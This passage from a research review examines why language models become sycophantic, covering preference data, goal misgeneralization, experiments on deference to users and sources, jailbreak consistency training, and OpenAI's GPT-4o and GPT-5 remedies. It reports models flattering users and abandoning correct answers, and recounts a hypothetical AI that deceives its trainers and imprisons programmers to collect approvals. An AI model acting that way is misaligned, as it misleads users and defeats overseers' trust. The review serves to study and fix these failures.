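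Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, asked whether this sort of damage comes from warmth itself or from how researchers build the training data. They studied a different failure, in which warm models become easier to talk into producing harmful material. Their data paired disagreeable users with warm replies that calmed the conversation, so that warmth no longer went with giving in. This is equivalent to moving the coin in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

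### Preference data without visible sycophancy

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* provides a second candidate, from the training of OLMo 3. For about half of the comparisons used in preference training, OLMo's developers took one answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and marked the large model's answer as preferred without asking anyone to judge the two. This is an inexpensive way to teach quality because the large model's answers are usually better.

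The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. OLMo 3 did this 12% of the time before training on the full set of comparisons and 32% of the time afterward. Yet the comparisons contained almost nothing that resembled this behaviour. Only 4% had more than one turn, and the preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

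Swapping the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, produced a model that gave way just 0.6% of the time. Across 15 models trained using different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in how often the models gave way.

The feedback was mostly sound on individual comparisons, and sycophancy appeared in a situation they hardly covered, which favours classifying it as goal misgeneralization. But the comparisons as a whole taught the model to write more like one teacher, the large model, and less like the other. Applied to a conversation where the user objects, the same rule would reward giving in, because the large model tends to give in. Whether the feedback was correct therefore depends on whether we judge the rewards the model received or the rule that produced them.

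### How far a trained habit spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how a habit learned on one topic carries over to others. They trained five open models on answers that were deliberately sycophantic or deliberately unsafe, all on a single topic such as medical advice, then tested the models on different topics. The two rates approximately followed a straight line after a transformation:

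Φ⁻¹(rate on a new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe advice 84% of the time on the training topic would give it about 31% of the time on the new one. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so the two rates were nearly equal. For example, a model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them almost as often about sport.

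The line was similar across models. When the researchers predicted each model's behaviour from the others, the median R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing only the last three layers of a model reduced the spread of unsafe advice but had little effect on the spread of sycophancy.

These models learned from sycophantic examples, so they are not cases of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct training. But they show how easily someone could mistake the effects of flawed training for goal misgeneralization. Suppose raters reward flattery about poems but judge medical answers well. If the chatbot then flatters patients, an investigator who checks only the medical comparisons will find nothing wrong and may blame generalization, although the poem ratings caused the problem.

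The result also bears on whether sycophancy is projectable. Findings about this form of sycophancy seem to hold across topics, whereas the density of one piece of jade may not hold for another. The findings may not hold across kinds of sycophancy, which the experiment did not test.

### The dispute over outer and inner misalignment

Rohin Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as another name for inner misalignment. But Shah later thought that most attempts to sort failures into outer and inner misalignment are confused, partly because of a quiz he gave to at least ten full-time alignment researchers.

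In the first scenario, an AI system writes changes to a program and earns a reward each time human programmers approve one. During training, the programmers approve every useful change and reject the rest. After deployment, the system imprisons people and forces them to spend all day approving useless changes. In the second scenario, the system behaves the same way, but during training it was already planning to take over and wrote useful changes only to trick the programmers.

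Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more information, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner or ambiguous.

This was a small, informal survey, and some of the answers may have been more consistent than they look. Someone could reasonably think the first scenario was probably outer misalignment, then change their mind after learning about the plot. One reader said they reasoned this way, but Shah doubted that more than one person in the survey did. The researchers also quickly changed their answers once they discussed the scenarios.

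Shah's main argument, which does not depend on the survey, is that the definitions do not determine how to classify the cases. One definition compares what the designers wanted with the objective they trained on. In the quiz, that objective could be "write useful changes, as judged by a programmer", which the system fails at, or "get programmers to click approve", which it achieves. Choosing between these objectives requires deciding what reward the imprisoned programmers' clicks would have earned, and nothing in training establishes that.

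Under another definition, the category depends on whether the training feedback was good. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both scenarios are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for good reasons, the second scenario becomes outer misalignment, which is the opposite of what almost everyone said.

Sycophancy raises the same problem in an ordinary setting. A user correctly states that 18 − 12 is 6, the model agrees without checking, and the rater approves. The rater has rewarded both the correct answer and the model's bad reason for giving it.

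John Wentworth had argued earlier, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, that a failure to generalize is always an outer alignment failure if training fully optimizes its objective. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that only ran right could earn full reward on the training levels, so the levels and reward together poorly specified what the designers wanted. Critics replied that training situations never match the real world exactly, so almost every failure would count as outer. Wentworth later accepted that his critics' definitions, which treat generalization errors as inner failures, divide the problem sensibly, but he still thought the names were misleading.

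### Sorting failures by their causes

Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, suggests classifying a failure by its main cause. It is outer misalignment if the main cause was incorrect rewards in training, and inner misalignment if it was the model's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. This avoids having to guess what reward the model would have received in a new situation. Another researcher gave a stronger reason to ignore such guesses, which is that a reward never given in training cannot have influenced the model. Two reward models might score flattery of grieving users differently, but if no grieving users appeared in training and the reward models agreed on everything that did, they would produce the same chatbot. It would then make little sense to call the chatbot's flattery outer misalignment in one case and inner in the other.

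The objection also weakens the test of scoring a sycophantic answer with the reward model. The score is evidence about the cause only if training included similar conversations.

Ngo accepts that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a model does. He suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would prevent it, and clearly inner if almost any change to the rewards would fail to prevent it.

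The OLMo 3 results show that this measure can classify the same failure as either inner or outer. Removing up to 60,000 of the comparisons that seemed most responsible for sycophancy left the model just as sycophantic, so the failure looks inner. But changing which models wrote the answers had a large effect, so the failure looks outer if changes to the process that produced the data count.

Shah raises a similar difficulty for mixed cases, since nobody has said how much bad feedback makes a failure outer. In the mathematical model in *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), sycophancy requires both biased feedback and a chatbot that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. Because its own answers determine what feedback it sees, a chatbot that always agrees may never get the evidence that would correct its belief. The model assumes that a chatbot chooses answers by predicting their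 consequences, when agreeing may just be a habit, but it shows how each fault could sustain the other.

Shah concludes that researchers should stop classifying every failure as outer or inner. CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, but many failures don't fit clearly into any category. He prefers to ask how good the feedback was and how wide a range of situations the training covered, which a developer can examine separately.

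Defenders of the terms reply that the terms still describe two distinct threats, even if they classify past failures badly. Outer misalignment is the danger that faulty rewards will lead to harm, and inner misalignment is the danger that a model will pursue a bad objective whether or not its rewards were faulty. A company can take precautions against both without assigning each failure to one of them. For sycophancy, it could check whether its raters prefer agreement and test the chatbot on sad, insistent or mistaken users who were rare in training.

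## Sycophancy as giving too much weight to the prompt

Explanations based on biased preferences, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization all trace sycophancy to a model's training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad start instead from in-context updating, their term for how a trained model revises its answers when the prompt contains new information. Models need to do this. If a user pastes in this morning's news, a model should drop any out-of-date facts it learned in training. They attribute factual sycophancy to excessive updating, in which the model treats a user's bare assertion as stronger evidence than it is.

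On this view, whether an update is reasonable depends on the support the claim had at the time, not on whether it turned out to be true. A model that follows a misprint in a good textbook has updated reasonably, while one that follows a user's lucky guess has given the guess too much weight, even though its answer is now right.

### The same claim from different sources

If this account is correct, models should also follow wrong claims from sources other than the user, and more often when the source seems reliable. Shapira and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a sentence supporting a wrong option and attributed it to different sources, such as the user ("I believe the answer is B"), a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

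Every kind of source changed the models' answers, and credible sources changed them far more often than the user did. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). For most models, a user's report that a tool had returned the answer had nearly as much effect as the tool's own output, although a user could easily make up such a report.

People often mention an expert's opinion because they share it, so a model that follows a professor might still be trying to please the user. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts in which the user backed one wrong answer and another source backed a different one. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

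But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or stranger, and it is hard to see why the user's word should be better evidence.

### Who sees the answer

In the next experiment, the researchers told the models in the prompt either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong suggestion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The researchers also confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when a decision depended on it.

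This is good evidence that the models weren't agreeing to win over whoever was watching. It is weaker evidence against biased raters as the cause. If training had rewarded agreement often enough, the model could have a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on an audience, just as people nod while talking on the phone. Both versions of the prompt also said that only correctness would affect the score, so a model that sought approval only to raise its score had no reason to agree in either case.

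### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model that support sycophancy, to see what else those parts do. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For each weight *w*, the researchers estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss, which is higher when the model finds an answer less probable:

predicted change in loss = −w × (slope of the loss as w changes)

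If a weight is 0.5 and the slope of the loss on a sycophantic answer is −0.2, setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make that answer less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They set to zero the 1,000 other weights that seemed to contribute most to sycophantic answers, or about one in ten million.

On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user in 37.5% of cases, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and most scores on general tests changed little.

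The researchers chose which weights to prune using only claims from users, but pruning also made both models less responsive to claims from experts, textbooks and tools. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer, in log-odds.

| Model | Claim | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
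| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong, from the user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct, from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, the treatment for sycophancy interfered with useful corrections more than it reduced sycophancy. It interfered with them less in Qwen, so the size of this side effect seems to depend on the model.

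The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The weights it picked out overlapped with those selected for sycophancy by 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Two selections for sycophancy, using different examples, overlapped by 85% and 70%, while the overlap between sycophancy and plain factual recall was about 1%. Sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources therefore share some of their mechanism, but probably not all of it.

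### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

If the same process handles bad suggestions and good corrections, weakening it will make a model resist both. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern across models. Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 on users' suggestions, adopting 21% against Sonnet's 78%, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, against Sonnet's 98%.

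Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus can have accepted at most 54% of the correct ones from a trustworthy source, even if it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how often its sources are right.

Models can also differ in how readily they change their first answers, so the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy within each model. They used system prompts that warned against deferring to users but didn't mention other sources, and they also used steering in the open models. These measures reduced deference to other sources too, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones).

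Other researchers have found the same side effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports on models trained on examples of resisting users. When these models got a question wrong and a user offered the right answer, they accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time, depending on the model. Models trained with the paper's own method, which trains their reasoning, accepted it 64.8% to 79.6% of the time. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering a Llama model against sycophancy also made it agree less with correct statements, though it reduced sycophantic agreement much more.

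The trade-off may look worse than it is because of how researchers test for it. Shapira and colleagues' behavioural prompts asked only for the letter of an option. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models a question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied how much the model could write before its final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words).

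| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With more room, the model abandoned somewhat more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. If *a* is the model's starting accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

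change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

A challenge therefore helps only if *a* is below c / (c + k). For the longer replies this threshold is 76%, and Qwen3-4B's starting accuracy was 66%. A model with the same c and k that was right 90% of the time would lose accuracy, because it would have more right answers to abandon. So it can make sense for a very accurate model to change its answers less readily, at least when the user offers no reason.

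Lee also trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, as if both changes came from one tendency to switch answers. It did not improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence when replies were long. Shapira and colleagues may therefore have measured the link where it is strongest. However, Lee tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the bare challenge gave them no new evidence.

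### How far a model should move

To say that a model gives users too much weight, we need some idea of the right amount. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, take theirs from Bayes' rule, which sets out how a piece of evidence E should change the probability of an outcome X:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. The buyer then raises their offer, which the model estimates would happen in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and 20% of those that don't. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability should be 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 56%. This test checks whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, so it works even for moral questions with no agreed answer.

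Atwell and colleagues then added either a named third party's opinion or the user's to the prompt and asked for the same estimate again. If the model in the example estimated 60% when Emma expected a deal and 75% when the user did, the extra effect of the opinion being the user's would be the difference in log-odds, about 0.69.

With the paper's simplest way of asking for estimates, this extra effect was positive in all six models reported, but its size varied greatly. GPT-4o-mini's estimates moved 0.40 in total, of which 0.32 came from including anyone's opinion in the prompt, so the excessive-updating account of sycophancy fits it well. Llama 3.2 3B's estimates moved slightly away from a third party's opinion and 0.62 towards the user's, which looks more like special deference to users.

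However, this standard leaves out any evidence in the user's opinion, because Atwell and colleagues compare the model's estimate with what the buyer's offer alone would justify. If users expected a deal in 80% of the negotiations that ended in one and 40% of those that didn't, their opinion would double the odds. The right estimate would then be 72%, and the model that said 75% would hardly be sycophantic. Nobody knows these percentages for most conversations.

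Training a model to be consistent reduced its bias towards the user. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on some of its own most consistent estimates, using the same target whether or not anyone had expressed an opinion. The extra effect of an opinion coming from the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model was still easy to sway.

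### Sycophancy and jailbreaks as one failure

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that sycophancy is similar. In both cases, a model that behaves well when asked plainly behaves badly when the prompt adds something that should make no difference.

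To fix this, they train the model to ignore the addition. In the simpler version, they record the model's answer to the plain prompt, then train it to give that answer to the altered prompt. In the other version, they train the model's activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one. The table gives results for two Google models, in percent. The sycophancy column comes from models trained on sycophancy examples, and the other columns come from models trained on jailbreaks.

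| Model | Training | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Complies with harmful jailbreaks | Answers harmless requests that look harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match answers | 89.2 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match activations | 86.7 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8 | 76.4 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Match answers | 79.5 | 11.0 | 89.4 |
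| Gemma 3 27B | Match activations | 80.1 | 56.3 | 100.0 |

The same kind of training therefore reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks. This doesn't show that they are the same failure, because Irpan and colleagues trained against each separately and did not report whether training against sycophancy also stopped jailbreaks. In Gemma 3 27B, the two versions of the training worked about equally well on sycophancy but very differently on jailbreaks, which suggests that the failures differ in some way that affects how to fix them.

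This grouping also conflicts with the idea of in-context updating. Irpan and colleagues treat the user's opinion as irrelevant, whereas Shapira and colleagues treat it as weak evidence. A user's opinion is irrelevant to what 18 − 12 is, but a user who disputes the model's description of their own symptoms probably knows better. In the sycophancy training, the user always preferred a wrong answer, so the model could learn to ignore users. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. They checked general knowledge and willingness to answer harmless requests, but not whether the models still accepted users' correct suggestions.

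### Where preference training could come in

Excessive updating explains false agreement about facts better than it explains flattery. When Shapira and colleagues pruned models, the share of positive feedback on users' work stayed at about 49% in Llama and rose from 42% to 48% in Qwen. Measures of emotional validation hardly changed. These results fit Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that models represent praise separately from agreement.

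Even on factual questions, researchers disagree about whether a model that agrees with a user has revised its answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found attention heads that signal that a statement is false, both when a model judges it in isolation and when a user asserts it. Disabling these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed. Pandey concludes that models detect the user's error but agree anyway.

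But a model that weighs evidence would also need to register that a claim conflicts with what it knows. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified other heads that carry the user's opinion forward before the model settles on an answer. Disabling a small set of these in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. The answer may depend on the balance between the two signals, in which case "overruled" would be hard to distinguish from "outweighed". The balance may also work differently when a user only asks "Are you sure?", since Chen and colleagues found that this question recruited a largely different set of heads.

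Training could have set that balance. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models rely more on what the user said and less on the assistant's earlier turns. Yet *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models were generally at least as likely as instruction-tuned ones to follow claims that contradicted their knowledge. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model harder to sway overall while increasing the user's influence relative to the assistant's earlier turns. The evidence is mixed, since the studies used different tests and each found a Qwen model that behaved differently from the others.

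If raters prefer agreement, preference training could be one reason a model gives more weight to what users say. Biased preferences and excessive updating would then be parts of the same explanation, because the biased preferences would teach the model to trust users too much, and that trust would make it update too far on their claims. Better preference data might then make the model less deferential to users without making it ignore textbooks, provided the comparisons also included users who were right to object.

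## Which remedies depend on the diagnosis

Remedies for sycophancy differ in how much a developer needs to know about its cause. Better preference data would help most if raters' choices had taught the model to defer to users. Using a system prompt to instruct the model not to flatter could work even if it had learned to flatter in some other way.

### Treating reward hacking without a reward

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls sycophancy a basic form of reward hacking. But it tested PaLM, a family of base models, and Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. Neither had been trained with reinforcement learning, so their sycophancy could not have come from reward hacking.

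Instruction tuning made the smallest PaLM model repeat users' opinions 26% more often. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tuning examples may not have taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. Their remedy fits this explanation better than it fits the label "sycophancy". They turned sentences from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each example, an invented user agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the researchers trained the model to judge the claim correctly either way.

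The remedy did depend on whether the model already knew the answer. If it didn't, the user in the examples would seem to be right at random, and the model might learn to guess. The researchers therefore removed every claim that the model misjudged without seeing a user's opinion. With this filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM rejected almost all wrong sums even when the user endorsed them, whereas it behaved erratically without the filter. Even with the filter, the smallest model began agreeing with every wrong sum, probably because some of its correct answers during filtering had been guesses.

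On questions of opinion, the treated models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that the improvement averaged 20% on questions about language research and did not carry over to politics or philosophy. A 20% improvement on one of three question sets would average about 7% across all three, which fits the published range. The invented users in the training examples were all linguistics professors, so the models may have learned to resist users' views mainly in that setting.

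Wei and colleagues also could not check whether the treated models still agreed with users whose sums were correct, because the untreated models did not reliably recognize correct sums.

The treatment took only 20 minutes to six hours on Google's chips, and nobody had to establish how the models had become sycophantic. Still, the review by Ye and colleagues cites the paper for attributing sycophancy to badly specified rewards.

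### Penalizing what a reward model detects

Developers who do train with a reward can subtract a penalty for agreement, as in the formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived, but they need a way to detect agreement. Papadatos and Freedman looked for one inside the reward model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on about 400 sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Some examples showed the assistant agreeing with a user who was right, and the researchers labelled these as non-sycophantic so that the probe would not object to all agreement. They then changed the reward:

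new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

They tested this on comments about poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which of the comments was more positive. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. They then applied best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 comments per prompt. As the number of comments grew, sycophancy rose under the original reward from UltraRM, a public reward model, but fell under the reward with the penalty.

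A repeat of the test used Starling-RM, a reward model trained entirely on AI-generated preferences. Selecting responses by its original reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. The penalty therefore helped whether or not the reward model originally favoured flattery, so a developer could have used it without knowing whether theirs did.

The probe had an advantage, though, because a quarter of its training examples were comments on poems that the user liked or disliked, and the test used this same form of sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman also used the penalized reward only to select among finished answers. Training a model on that reward would put more pressure on the probe, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

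A penalty can also replace one form of sycophancy with another. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 points to praise for a weak business plan, 2.8 to advice that takes the plan's premise for granted, and 2.5 to a reply that questions the premise. If the probe detects only the praise and takes off one point, praise drops to 2.0 and the advice scores highest. The chatbot then stops praising weak plans but still doesn't question them. This is more likely if the original fault is a preference for anything pleasing than if it is a preference for praise alone, because in the first case other pleasing replies still score well.

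### Raters, principles, steering and prompts

Changing the raters depends most directly on the diagnosis. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers validated the user more often (38% against 33%) and were more often indirect (58% against 54%), but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing (18% against 19%). Changing the raters might therefore reduce validation a little, but these figures give no reason to expect that it would make a model question a user's assumptions.

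Yang and colleagues found a similar division in their open models. Validation and indirectness rose sharply during instruction tuning, while the base models already accepted users' framing at high rates. They argue that remedies aimed only at the preference stage may not be enough, and that developers' choices of training data may matter more than what raters prefer.

Some developers replace human raters with a model, whose judgments they can guide with written principles such as "prefer the answer that corrects the user's mistake". Sharma and colleagues mention this approach, which assumes that the judging model does not share the raters' bias. Starling-RM is indirect evidence that it can work. However, the model that supplied Starling-RM's preferences was itself prone to sycophancy, and Papadatos and Freedman thought Starling-RM might have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. The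 chatbot Starling's developers trained with this reward model was slightly more sycophantic than the model they started from.

Steering requires no theory of training, but it requires a direction that controls the behaviour. Yang and colleagues steered three models on 20 prompts in which users expressed misguided beliefs. Steering away from sycophancy lowered the models' average sycophancy scores by 5 to 11 points out of 100, but with so few prompts, only the largest reduction was clearly bigger than the uncertainty. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier experiment on Llama 2 in which adding and subtracting the sycophancy direction both reduced sycophancy.

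Cheng and colleagues tested two Llama models that other researchers had steered towards truthfulness. Each score is the rate at which a model does something minus the rate at which people do it. On requests for advice, the larger steered model scored 0.18 for validation, compared with 0.56 for its ordinary version. The smaller steered model scored 0.56, hardly different from its ordinary version's 0.59. Both steered models accepted unsupported assumptions more often than their ordinary versions.

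Instructions in the prompt can have equally uneven effects. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be less sycophantic where appropriate, it accepted users' framing far less often than people do, but its validation score on requests for advice rose from 0.56 to 0.71.

| Remedy | Assumed cause | Expected result if the assumption is wrong | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the raters or their instructions | Raters prefer agreement | Sycophancy from earlier training, or from errors in the reward model, remains | Preferred answers validate more but do not accept framing more (Cheng and colleagues) |
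| Feedback from written principles | Human judgment is biased and the judging model's is not | The judging model passes on its own bias | Indirect and mixed, from one reward model trained on AI preferences (Papadatos and Freedman) |
| Penalize measured agreement | None, if the measure detects the behaviour | Forms that the measure misses remain or grow | Reduced biased feedback with two reward models (Papadatos and Freedman) |
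| Fine-tune on synthetic examples | The model knows the truth but has not learned to separate it from the user's opinion | The model guesses, or resists only in familiar settings | Worked on false sums in larger models, less well on opinions (Wei and colleagues) |
| Steering | One internal direction controls the behaviour | Little changes, or other behaviours change too | Small average reductions in three models (Yang and colleagues) |
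| System prompt | The model can recognize sycophancy and follow the instruction | Little changes, or the model overcorrects | One form fell and another rose in GPT-4o (Cheng and colleagues) |

### GPT-4o in April and May 2025

OpenAI used or planned several of these remedies after the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

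OpenAI published two different explanations of the failure within days of each other. One, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This is a version of the biased-preference explanation, in which users' immediate reactions are a poor guide to what serves them.

In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed several changes for jointly weakening the primary reward signal. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

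The second explanation depends on how the rewards are weighted as well as on what users prefer. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering answer 2 points more. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points, although users' preferences haven't changed. A developer could fix this by collecting better ratings or giving the existing ones less weight, without deciding whether to call the problem "biased preferences" or "reward hacking".

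The diagnosis would have been more useful before the launch. OpenAI's standard automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release tracked sycophancy. Its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some of them raised doubts anyway, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user trial.

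The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the new training rewards. If users' ratings favoured flattery, that bias would have affected both the training and the trial. Anyone who suspected this would have had a reason to give the trial less weight than the testers' doubts.

OpenAI's repairs presupposed different things about the cause.

| Repair | Category it presupposes |
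| --- | --- |
| Change the system prompt | None |
| Restore the previous version | None, only that the update introduced the problem |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Biased preference data |
| Revise the core training techniques | A fault in training, of no particular kind |
| Test for sycophancy and let bad results block a launch | None, but someone must decide which behaviours count |
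| Let users choose a personality or give their own instructions | A mismatch between the model's manner and the user's taste |

The last repair could conflict with the others. Someone who dislikes effusive praise could turn it off, but someone who wants to hear that their plan is brilliant could also choose a more agreeable personality. That choice is harmless if sycophancy is a matter of style, but not if the chatbot is endorsing false beliefs.

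### Putting the measurement into GPT-5's reward

OpenAI trained its next major model directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than further training. The company took conversations resembling real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal.

On OpenAI's own test, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common from the standard GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Like the Unified Protocol for anxiety disorders, this training did not require a precise diagnosis. It could work whether the earlier problem had come from the ratings, the balance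 of rewards or the instruction data.

ELEPHANT's results are less favourable because it measures separately the behaviours that a single score combines. Cheng and colleagues used requests for advice, posts by people a Reddit community had judged to be at fault, statements containing unsupported assumptions, and conflicts described from both sides.

| Behaviour | Material | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
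| Validates the user | Advice | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Validates the user | User at fault | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Avoids clear guidance | Advice | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Avoids clear guidance | User at fault | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Accepts the user's framing | Advice | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Accepts the user's framing | User at fault | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Accepts the user's framing | Unsupported assumptions | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Accepts both sides' framing | Conflicts | 0.74 | 0.81 |
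| Tells both sides they are not at fault | Conflicts | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The scores for advice and for users at fault are differences between the model's rates and people's. Those for assumptions are differences from 50%, and those for conflicts are the share of cases in which the model did the same for both sides.

GPT-5 was less validating and much more direct than GPT-4o, but it accepted users' framing more often on three of the four kinds of material. Getting the tone right is not enough if the advice starts from an unchecked assumption. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user wrote that they had a "psycho girlfriend". GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviours instead of labels, whereas a model that accepted the framing assumed that the girlfriend was behaving in concerning ways.

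The comparison cannot isolate the effect of OpenAI's training, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Cheng and colleagues also used a GPT-4o version from November 2024, which was older than the withdrawn update. Results may also depend on whether researchers use a chat interface or an API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared replies from chat interfaces with those from the APIs that researchers often use, and found that the two sets of replies differed on measures adapted from ELEPHANT.

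### When a remedy reaches unmeasured forms

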